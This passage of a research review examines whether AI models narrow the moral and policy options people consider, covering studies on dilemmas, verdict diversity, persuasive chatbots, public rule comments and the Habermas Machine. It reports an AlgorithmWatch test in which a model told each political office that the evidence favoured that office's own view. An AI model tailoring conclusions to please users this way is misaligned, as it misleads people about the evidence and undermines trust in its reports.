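Across the two sets combined, people chose the alternatives 61 percent of the time and models 60 percent. People chose human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives about equally often, but models chose GPT-5's twice as often as the human-written ones, and all 15 models favoured GPT-5's to some degree. On average, models chose the human-written alternatives less often than the 50 percent expected by chance, and GPT-5's much more often.

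If models prefer options that a model wrote, they could narrow the range of options even after people have come up with their own. For example, if an officer asked a model to make a shortlist from 20 proposals, half from colleagues and half from a chatbot, the model would be more likely to drop the colleagues' proposals.

However, the two sets covered different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues caution that the gap could come from the dilemmas themselves, or from the wording, detail and quality of the alternatives. The human writers could also skip dilemmas they found intractable, which may have made their set different. A general difference in quality seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people's choices barely changed between the sets. But models may respond more than people do to a detailed, clearly worded option.

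GPT-5 also wrote or expanded the two original options in every dilemma. When the alternatives were human-written, the models therefore chose between two options worded by GPT-5 and two worded by a person. A preference for GPT-5's wording could explain why they so often avoided the alternatives. That preference explains the 82 percent less easily, because GPT-5 worded all four options in that set.

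The instructions probably explain part of that figure. The researchers told the models to consider whether each option was ethical and feasible and whether it helped resolve the conflict, which favours options designed to ease a conflict. When they gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt, the average share of alternatives across both sets fell from 58 to 49 percent.

People and models also often disagreed about particular dilemmas. The models chose an alternative in about two-thirds of the dilemmas where most people did, and an original option in half of the dilemmas where most people did. Choi and colleagues conclude that people and models agree most about moving beyond the original two options. But a model that picked alternatives in 60 percent of dilemmas, regardless of what people chose, would match people about 60 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second, only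 slightly less often than the models they tested.

### Which values gained and lost

Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every option with one to three of 16 values to see how the two new options changed the values behind the models' choices. In the advisor dilemmas, freedom's share of the values fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points across the seven models for which they report results. For GPT-5, it fell from 11.7 to 4.6 percent. Respect's share also fell, while wisdom's rose by 5.2 to 8.6 points.

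Freedom declined much less sharply in people's choices than in the models' values. In the agent dilemmas, its share of the models' values changed little, while people's choices shifted markedly towards it. So the models' shift away from freedom depends on the kind of dilemma, but where it occurs, it is much larger than people's.

Some of this shift may come from the labels. The study defines wisdom as sound judgment and careful consideration of consequences, which describes almost any sensible compromise. In the invented example, switching from B to C changes the label from freedom to wisdom, but the man loses little freedom because he can still refuse the shelter unless he is in danger. Coders could check for this by rating how much freedom each chosen option leaves the person, instead of listing its main values.

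### Better alternatives, but not necessarily more varied ones

To compare quality, Choi and colleagues used dilemmas for which both people and models had written alternatives. Evaluators recruited online compared the alternatives in pairs. Each percentage below is a source's average win rate against the other three.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise, overall preference | 29.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
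| Compromise, feasibility | 33.3% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Reframed, overall preference | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Reframed, feasibility | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |

The evaluators clearly preferred the models' alternatives to people's overall. They rated GPT-5's reframed alternatives highest overall, but about as feasible as people's and much less feasible than Claude's. Changing what a conflict is about may require cooperation from someone with no reason to give it, like the shelter's manager.

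Expert ratings showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 90 for reframing the conflict, compared with 60 for people. Scores for whether a reframed alternative was realistic in the scenario were much closer, at 79.5 for GPT-5 and 76 for people. Three philosophy specialists also rated the alternatives against checklists drawn from duty-based, outcome-based and virtue ethics. All three models outscored the human writers on each checklist, and GPT-5 scored highest.

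The human writers may be a weak baseline. They needed only enough English to complete the task, whereas the online evaluators were native speakers who may have preferred more fluent text. Alternatives also earned higher ratings for stating explicit trade-off rules and reframing the dilemma, which the prompts had told the models to do. Nobody tried the alternatives out, so the scores measure only how good they look on paper.

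Even if the models' alternatives are better, the study doesn't measure how much they vary across users. As with Doshi and Hauser's stories, better individual proposals can come with less variety across the group. If 20 outreach workers asked a model about the man with the dog and all got the same advice to check on him every hour, that advice could be rated better in every comparison and still be the only option the model gave them.

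The study's closest evidence is a comparison of the values behind reframed alternatives from people and six models. In the agent dilemmas, the three most common values made up 35 percent of the total for people and 35 to 48 percent for the models. In the advisor dilemmas, they made up 51 percent for people and 43 to 55 percent for the models. So the models' reframings drew on a narrower range of values in some cases but not in others. But these figures pool many dilemmas, so a model could draw on many values overall and still give every user the same answer to any one dilemma.

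A direct test would need many answers to the same dilemma. Researchers could ask 20 people to propose alternatives alone and another 20 to do so after consulting a model. They could also put the dilemma to the model in 20 separate chats, varying the wording as different users would. Coders who didn't know the source of each proposal would sort the proposals by course of action and by the value each one serves, then count the categories. Comparing the two groups of people would show which options only those working alone proposed, and the separate chats would show whether the model ever offered them.

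Choi and colleagues already have material for a first step, because all 15 models wrote one compromise and one reframed alternative for each of the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on, or 4,920 alternatives in total. Counting the distinct courses of action for each dilemma would show how much the models' alternatives overlap, though not how much one model repeats itself. Offering people's and GPT-5's alternatives side by side in the same dilemma would help settle whether the models favoured GPT-5's work because GPT-5 wrote it.

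### Verdicts on conflicts where people disagree

People with a personal problem often want to know whether they did wrong, not what else they could do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to that question with the spread of human answers. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 conflicts and 51,776 human judgments from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one case, someone with two children can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to.

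Models may have seen the forum's posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, about 32 per dilemma on average. For dilemma *i*, the error is the difference between two shares:

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

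Each *P* is the share of judgments in which the behaviour is rated acceptable. If 55 percent of people think it acceptable to refuse the brother, and 90 percent of a model's answers are "acceptable", the error is 0.35.

Among the single models, GPT models came closest to people's verdicts, with an average error of 0.25. The models did well where nearly everyone agreed, but the GPT models' error rose to about 0.34 where people were most divided. If people split evenly, an error of that size means a model gives the same verdict about 84 percent of the time. Combining several models' answers reduced the error in the most divided cases only to about 0.3. Thirty people who asked a model about the brother would mostly hear the same side, even though someone who asked 30 acquaintances might hear disagreement.

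Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2 percent. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's. Values such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare came up relatively more often in people's explanations.

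The gap looks smaller within a single dilemma. There the researchers used normalised entropy, which measures how evenly answers spread across *K* categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in category *k*. The score is 0 if every answer falls into one category and 1 if the answers spread evenly across all of them. The average score was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider in the cases that divided people most.

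The study compares one model with many people, and a single person who answered 30 times would probably repeat themselves too. That is still the relevant comparison if many people replace advice from different friends with advice from the same model. But the forum's users don't represent the public, and the models are now several generations old.

### The same story told differently

Real users would not all send a model the same text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much this matters with 2,939 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. Four models chose from five possible verdicts on who was at fault.

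The models rarely gave different answers to identical text. The researchers collected 15 answers to each of 200 conflicts, and the average entropy of GPT-4.1's answers was only 0.043. A single different answer out of 15 would give a conflict an entropy of 0.15, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same answer all 15 times in at least seven out of ten conflicts.

Small changes to the story, such as adding an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts across the four models. Changing the point of view, for example by having a neutral narrator describe the conflict instead of the person asking, altered 24.3 percent. The format of the request mattered even more. In a smaller test with three formats, a model gave the same verdict in all three for only 36 percent of cases.

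Two people with the same problem may therefore get different verdicts from the same model, so its advice is less uniform than the repeated answers suggest. But this variety contributes little to pluralism, because it comes from how people tell the story or set up the question rather than from considered disagreement about what they owe a brother or a friend.

### Growth or connection

If a model regularly favours one value, it could push many people in the same direction even when their problems differ. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, looked for such a pattern in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice for men and women. One person, for example, was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o identified one main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these into four broad values:

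- exploration and growth;
- achievement and impact;
- security and stability;
- benevolence and connection.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the two options in each dilemma. The researchers calculated each value's winning rate by averaging how often it beat each of the other three. In a hypothetical example, if growth beat security in 60 percent of their conflicts, connection in 65 percent and achievement in 52 percent, its winning rate would be 59 percent.

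Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. Growth beat connection and security but did not differ clearly from achievement. The models also gave more weight to security in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

Chen and colleagues see a risk that such advice will make people's values more alike. The three models lean the same way, but the study has no human choices to compare them with, so it can't show whether they lean more than people do. Perhaps most people would also advise a bored employee to take the new job. The models also had to pick one of two options, so they couldn't suggest a compromise such as moving to the city and visiting home every month.

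Models may lean towards independence when they have to take a side and towards caution when someone offers them a compromise. That would explain why they favour growth and often mention autonomy, yet freedom declines in the advisor dilemmas. The studies also used different dilemmas and different labels for values, so they may not have measured quite the same thing. Either way, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that models neglect freedom.

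### Can a chatbot change people's moral judgments?

A model's leanings matter more if people adopt them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do in two preregistered experiments. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that always argued from moral rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming someone, and one that always argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome.

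The researchers measured people's moral leanings with 20 dilemmas about causing harm. In ten of them, the harm brings a greater benefit, so rules and outcomes point in different directions. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against it. In its standard form, the method gives each person two scores:

$$U = r_{\text{small}} - r_{\text{great}}, \qquad D = \frac{r_{\text{great}}}{1-U}$$

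*r*-small is the share of small-benefit dilemmas in which the person rejects the harm, and *r*-great is the same share for great-benefit dilemmas. *U* measures how much the person responds to outcomes, and *D* measures how strongly they reject harm apart from that response. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten small-benefit dilemmas and four of ten great-benefit ones has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8.

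In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. After the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the outcome-based score. Two weeks later, when everyone judged them alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

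Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had accepted the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. But the final test used the same dilemmas people had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although that is less likely after two weeks.

The average can also shift without people's views converging. If three people start with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and each moves up by 0.1, they disagree as much as before. Their views become more alike only if those furthest from the chatbot's position move the most. Comparing the spread of scores within each group before and after the conversations would show whether they converged.

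The second experiment tested whether the chatbots' influence extended to policy judgments. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been built to discuss, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores, which in turn lowered their support for ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot also changed people's moral scores, but the researchers found no resulting effect on any policy.

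The researchers calculated these indirect effects by combining the chatbot's effect on people's moral scores with the relationship between those scores and support for a policy. Only the chatbot's effect on scores comes from random assignment, and the relationship between scores and support may not be causal, because people with high rule-based scores may oppose a policy for other reasons. An indirect effect can also be negative even if average support is the same with and without the chatbot, so it is weaker evidence than a drop in average support would be.

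The affected policies come from different political sides and include abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and harsher interrogation of terrorism suspects. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on rules worry more about causing harm through a new policy than about harm that continues under an existing one. A model that encouraged this attitude could make people less willing to adopt new options of any kind, even options it had suggested itself. But these chatbots argued for a single principle through 20 dilemmas in a row, and an ordinary chatbot that presents several sides might have a much smaller effect.

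## Which positions do models offer in policy work?

Some officials already take ideas from chatbots, but the public rarely learns what they asked or what they did with the answers. The evidence is better on what models produce when researchers give them policy tasks.

### What officials ask for

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. If he asks for new ideas each time, a session could add 8 to 15 suggestions to his own ideas.

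This account comes from *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Germany and Switzerland. When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) contains the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. It covers only a handful of fairly simple questions, such as which podcasts he should appear on. One question closer to policy was why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reports that ChatGPT listed ten barriers in reply. Kyle asked about causes rather than options, but a list of causes can still limit the options considered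 later. A minister who reads that firms lack skills will probably think of training, and may not ask whether some firms have good reasons to wait.

Singapore gives its officials chatbots designed partly for brainstorming. GovTech, the government's technology agency, says on its page *Pair* that the chatbot of that name helps with research, writing and generating ideas. About 50,000 officials, a third of the total, used it regularly by May 2025 (Abdullah, 2025, *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*). That figure doesn't separate officials who wanted ideas from those who wanted help with emails. GovTech also offers Ideathon, which teams use to brainstorm solutions with several models.

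*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the British think tank the Institute for Government, predicts that officials will curate long lists of model-written options. It warns that models tend to give "standard" answers unless users push them, and that a model's first draft may favour some political principles over others without the official noticing. These warnings are plausible, but the think tank did not measure how often either problem occurs.

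The tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 are the best-known suspected case of a chatbot shaping a decision. *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated* (Confino, 2025) explains that the rates matched a simple formula, the US trade deficit with a country divided by that country's exports to the US. For a country that sold the US $100 billion of goods and bought $60 billion, the formula would give 40 percent, which the administration would halve to get a 20 percent tariff. According to a Verge report cited by Fortune (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested versions of this formula when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits.

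Nobody has shown that officials got the formula from a chatbot, and AlgorithmWatch calls the case "admittedly unprovable". The chatbots' agreement is weak evidence because the formula is simple enough for a person to think of. The newspaper Dawn notes that the White House also objected to this account of the formula and published its own version. According to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots' answers included warnings that the method was crude and risky, so if officials did use a chatbot, they used the formula despite the warning.

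### Comments on 558 proposed rules

None of these cases shows which options officials would have considered without a model. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compares models' suggestions with what the public wrote about the same policies. Before US federal agencies finalise a rule, they normally publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026.

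Different groups raise different concerns. Economic issues were the main focus of 63 percent of industry comments, and legal issues were the main focus of 67 percent of law firms' comments. Unions' most common concern was safety. Comments can also change a rule. When an agency planned to restrict some airspace, one commenter pointed out that the restriction would apply on fewer than 36 days a year, and the agency made 36 days the limit in the final rule. An agency may therefore decide differently if nobody raises a particular point.

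DOCKETBench tests models on 558 rulemakings. It divides each draft rule into provisions, such as a single requirement or ban, and each public comment into claims, which are specific points about a provision. Copies of the same form letter count as one comment. The public made 43,371 distinct claims about these rules. Five models received summaries of each rule's provisions and predicted the claims the public would make.

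Precision and recall measure how well the two sets of claims match:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{model claims that match a human claim}}{\text{all model claims}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{human claims that match a model claim}}{\text{all human claims}}$$

Suppose residents make ten distinct claims about a proposed ban on camping in parks. A model lists eight claims, two of them each matching a different one of the residents' claims. Its precision is 2/8, or 25 percent, and its recall is 2/10, or 20 percent. If it then adds 24 more claims and three of them match residents' claims it had missed, recall rises to 50 percent but precision falls to 16 percent.

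Recall matters more than precision for the range of options, because it measures how much of what people proposed would reach a council that read only the model's list. Low precision could mean that the model's other claims are irrelevant, or that they are good points nobody else had raised.

The table shows the results. In the last two columns, each model answered as seven different interest groups and the researchers pooled its answers.

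| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision with personas | Recall with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | – | – |

Without personas, the models missed about 60 to 73 percent of the public's claims on average. One person asked to predict everyone's comments would probably miss most of them too, so this doesn't show that a model is narrower than an individual official. The length of the models' lists also limited how many claims they could match. GPT-5-mini wrote about 47 claims per rule, whether the public had made three or nearly 13,000. The researchers compared each model claim with only the three most similar human claims, so a list of 47 could match at most 141.

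Most of the models' unmatched claims were still relevant to the debate. Between 55 and 63 percent of all model claims were on the same topic as a human claim but made a different point, and another 8 to 17 percent had no close human counterpart. Nobody assessed whether these were good points, so the test can't show how many useful options the models might have added.

### Many provisions, one kind of request

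The models' comments covered 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a rule, compared with 46 percent for people, who concentrated on the few they cared about most. But GPT-5-mini's comments usually contained the same kind of request and the same kind of reason.

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the provision | 5.1% | 30.4% |
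| Support the provision | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Provide information | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Ask for an exemption | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from technical points | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Argue from law | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Argue from economics | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Argue from norms, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first five rows describe what a claim asks for and the other six describe its argument. A procedural argument might be that a provision is unclear or doesn't explain how an agency will carry it out. Two randomly chosen GPT-5-mini claims make the same kind of request 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two human claims. They use the same kind of argument 41 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for human claims.

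For the camping ban, such a model might suggest a clearer definition of a tent, a longer notice period and a better appeals process, all of which would keep the ban in place. A resident who thinks it wrong to punish people for sleeping outside wants the council to drop the ban, a position GPT-5-mini rarely took. A council could get a long list of amendments from a model and still not see the case for having no ban.

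The task may explain part of this pattern. The models received only summaries of the provisions, not the agency's reasons for proposing them. The prompt also included instructions to make concrete points about particular requirements and thresholds, which invites amendments. However, it also included instructions to consider advocacy groups and ordinary individuals, many of whom argue from values or experience. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of draft rules leads models to write like lawyers and agency staff, but they did not test this.

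*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) found a similar difference when a model filled in surveys about government policies. The model often described the steps for carrying out a policy where people described its broader aims. But it was working from text collected online, so it may simply have repeated the details in its sources.

### Which groups the models agreed with

Spangher and colleagues also examined which commenters the models agreed with. They compared claims only when a model and a commenter addressed the same point, and calculated how often the two took the same position. For example, if a union asks for a lower cap on working hours, a model that also proposes a lower cap agrees with it, and one that proposes a higher cap opposes it. Between 21 and 33 percent of the models' claims could be compared this way.

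| | Government bodies | Industry | Individuals | Advocacy groups | Experts | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 59% | 57% | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 60% | 59% | 55% | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 44% | 41% | 44% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 49% | 40% | 46% |
| Other commenters | – | 77% | 86% | 71% | – | – |

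Government bodies here are commenters such as state agencies, not the agency that proposed the rule. All five models agreed with unions less often than with industry, but GPT-5's gap was only seven points and could be due to chance. The last row shows how often randomly chosen people agreed with other commenters, where there were enough cases to tell.

The low figures for unions may not mean that models are especially biased against them. The paper's main text argues that models disagree with unions even more than other commenters do, but its appendix concludes that they don't. In one comparison, people who had commented on other rules from the same agency agreed with only 14 percent of unions' claims, compared with 23 to 36 percent of other groups' claims. There were too few union comments for a proper comparison within the same rulemakings.

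About half of the gap came from the kinds of arguments unions make. Three-quarters of their claims were about safety, compared with 14 percent of other groups' claims, and models tended to side against safety arguments no matter who made them.

The models did not omit unions' points more often than other groups' points. Each group's share of the human claims that the models reproduced was close to its share of the claims in the same rulemakings. This method could only detect large imbalances, but it suggests that the narrowing is more in the models' requests and ways of arguing than in which groups' points they include.

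Low agreement can also mean that a list covers both sides of an issue. For 18 percent of the human claims that models directly addressed, the same list contained one claim in favour and another against. This happened twice as often with unions' claims as with those of other groups. Including both sides lowers the agreement score, but it would usually leave a council better informed.

The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o-mini labelled whether two claims agreed. When four other models checked the pairs it had labelled as opposed, they confirmed only 18 to 33 percent and mostly classified the rest as making different points. A person who checked 52 pairs of every kind accepted 86.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's labels. Two other models that labelled all the pairs also found the lowest agreement with unions, but ranked the five tested models differently. The table is therefore better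 evidence about differences between groups than about differences between models.

### What personas changed

For the persona test, each model wrote separate lists as a company, a union, an advocacy group, an expert organisation, a government body, a law firm and an individual. Together these lists raised recall by 12 to 27 percentage points. Much of the increase came from length, because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims as before. The exception, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote only about half as many but still covered more of the public's claims, so personas may have made its list more varied.

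Taking on a group's persona barely helped models make the claims that group actually made. The models' claims matched that group's claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. The personas did change which side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with unions' claims 76 percent of the time when writing as a government body, but 51 percent when writing as an individual.

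These differences largely cancelled out when the researchers pooled the GPT models' lists. Overall agreement with unions fell from 48 to 47 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 61 to 56 percent for GPT-5, but rose from 26 to 44 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. An official who asks a model for the union's view may get a clear position without the concerns that real union members would raise. The personas were only short descriptions, so more detailed ones might work better.

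The researchers also gave GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules. Precision, the share of GPT-5's claims that matched something people had written, rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, which they see as a sign that models lack information more than instructions. But recall, the share of the public's claims that GPT-5 covered, fell from 37.8 to 28.6 percent.

### How much a prediction test can show

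DOCKETBench tests prediction, so a model that can think of other options could still do badly because it misjudges what people will write. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) provides separate evidence that models predict policy preferences poorly. It had models choose between pairs of policy proposals from Chile. Their choices matched people's 53 to 61 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Each proposal's popularity with other people was a better predictor. A request for ten different ways to regulate an industry could therefore produce a wider range than DOCKETBench suggests.

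The models are also out of date. GPT-5 was the newest of the five, and the researchers used a setting that gave it little time to reason. More importantly, the study did not examine how a model's help changes what people write. Some commenters may have used a chatbot, but the researchers did not try to identify them. People who use a chatbot to comment on a rule usually have a complaint of their own. A model might help them express it more forcefully, or it might turn outright opposition into a polite request for an amendment, and the study can't show which is more common.

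### Proposals for Chinese social security

In a smaller study, models given an open request for reforms proposed bolder ideas. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten research papers on Chinese social security. They gave the remaining text to GPT-4o and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and asked for new recommendations. Three experts then ranked the proposals from both models and the original researchers without knowing who had written them.

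DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o ranked last for nine. In their comments, the experts said DeepSeek-R1 proposed more novel and wide-ranging reforms than the researchers had, with more specific measures and numerical targets, but they considered its proposals weaker on cost, risk and ease of implementation. GPT-4o's proposals were often vague and relied on few policy tools. The study is therefore good evidence that one model proposes wider-ranging and more novel reforms, but not that models in general do.

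One paper dealt with insurance for delivery riders and couriers. DeepSeek-R1's list included self-service terminals at delivery stations and a points system that would give people with good contribution records priority for school places and public housing. The researchers had proposed neither, but they had proposed a longer minimum contribution period for pensions and better cover for outpatient care, which were missing from the model's list. A ministry that read both lists would therefore consider more options than one that read only the researchers' list or replaced it with the model's.

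The points system also shows why a novel proposal can be hard to rank. It might persuade more riders to contribute, but it would make a child's chance of a school place depend partly on a parent's insurance record. Experts could agree that the system is new and well designed but disagree about whether it is fair.

Some features of the study may have favoured DeepSeek-R1. Ke and colleagues used it to shorten the researchers' recommendations from full paragraphs to bullet points, so that the experts couldn't identify them by their format. People checked the shortened versions, but the shortening may still have removed details and reasons that would have made the proposals more convincing. The papers also came out before the test, so the models may have seen their recommendations in training.

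In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), evaluators found most recommendations from GPT-4o and two other models relevant, and subject experts considered the majority practical enough to act on. Like the ratings of alternatives in moral dilemmas, these ratings don't show how much a model's proposals would vary from one official to the next.

The Chinese and American results need not conflict, because they compare models with different groups of people. DeepSeek-R1's list was broader than the recommendations from a single paper, whereas DOCKETBench compared models with everyone who had commented on a rule. A model's list could easily contain more ideas than one research team's and still leave out most of what the public would propose. The requests also differed, and a request to review a draft rule invites amendments more than a request to propose any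 reform does.

### Different answers for different politicians

Models can also adapt their answers to the user, which makes the answers more varied but may not give anyone more options. AlgorithmWatch tested this with a request from a fictional policy analyst who had received two emails about AI regulation. In one, the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, supported strong rules to stop a few companies from dominating the market. In the other, the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor, worried that sweeping rules would burden smaller firms. Both offices asked which position the evidence most strongly supported.

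The model's draft reply to Esken's office described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's office described the evidence as favouring caution about regulation. Both conclusions were stated with medium confidence.

The emails differed in their concerns as well as their senders, so the names alone may not have reversed the answer. AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes made no difference, or where the model flagged that the request assumed a particular answer. The tests were small and did not measure how often reversals happen.

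When a reversal happens, a measure of how much the answers differ can be misleading. The table below compares several ways a model could answer the two offices.

| What the model provides | Positions each office reads | Positions across both offices |
|---|---|---|
| Support for each office's existing view | 1 | 2 |
| The same one-sided answer to both | 1 | 1 |
| The same briefing on both positions | 2 | 2 |
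| The same briefing with a third position added | 3 | 3 |

The answers in the first row differ the most, so they would get the highest diversity score. But each office reads only the position it already held, so the model adds no new positions. The answers in the last row are identical and would get the lowest possible score, yet each office learns about two positions it had not put forward, the other side's view and a plan for strict rules that apply only to the largest companies.

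Tailoring can still preserve variety. If the same one-sided answer would have persuaded one office to drop its view, tailored answers keep both positions in the debate. But neither office gets a reason to reconsider, and both may wrongly believe that the evidence supports them. Compromise could then be harder than if neither had asked the model.

Another AlgorithmWatch test changed only the source of an argument. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's output described it as implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. People might reasonably rate the argument higher when it comes from the foundation, since an argument that has persuaded a long-standing opponent may be unusually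 strong.

If a quotation contradicts everything else its supposed source has said, a model may have some reason to treat it as possibly fake. But a model that used the same test to shortlist submissions for an official could leave out proposals from groups that had changed their minds or broken with their usual allies. In a dispute between two settled camps, those may be the proposals neither camp would have thought of.

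## Does AI support for group deliberation bring out more positions or fewer?

A council that has settled into two camps may also use AI in the discussion itself. The AI could draft a statement that everyone can accept, help each member think before the meeting, or propose options nobody has raised. Each use could widen or narrow what the group considers.

| Job | How it could widen the range | How it could narrow the range |
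|---|---|---|
| Draft a shared statement | It combines views into a compromise that no member had proposed. | It leaves out positions that most members reject. |
| Help members think beforehand | Members bring up reasons and doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. | The same questions lead everyone to the same considerations. |
| Propose new options | It adds options that no member would have thought of. | Members accept its suggestions and stop looking for their own. |

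Most experiments on these systems measure agreement or the quality of the discussion, and very few count positions.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known system for drafting shared statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested with more than 5,000 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Group members never talk to each other directly. A round takes about 15 minutes:

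1. Around five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, based on all the opinions.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the members then rank the top four candidates themselves.
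5. The members see the winning statement, and each writes a private critique of it.
6. The first model writes new candidates that take the critiques into account, and the selection starts again. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. Suppose five councillors rank three statements on homelessness, one of which is a compromise to open more shelter beds this winter and start building permanent flats.

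| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Shelter beds | Compromise | Permanent flats |
| One | Compromise | Shelter beds | Permanent flats |
| Two | Permanent flats | Compromise | Shelter beds |

The compromise beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although only one councillor likes it best. But if that councillor preferred shelter beds to the compromise, shelter beds would beat both other statements by the same margin. A firm majority can therefore still get its way under this rule.

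A position also has no chance of winning if none of the candidate statements expresses it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original system prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism for making the candidates varied or representative. More recent work has tried to add variety when generating candidates. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares several ways of generating statements and favours giving the model a different persona each time.

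### More agreement, and some weight for the minority

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one participant in each of 75 groups to mediate and offered a bonus for popular statements. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. In other groups, people preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time.

People's views also moved closer together when they discussed an issue through an AI mediator. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side of the issue rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In a separate experiment, agreement didn't change when people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

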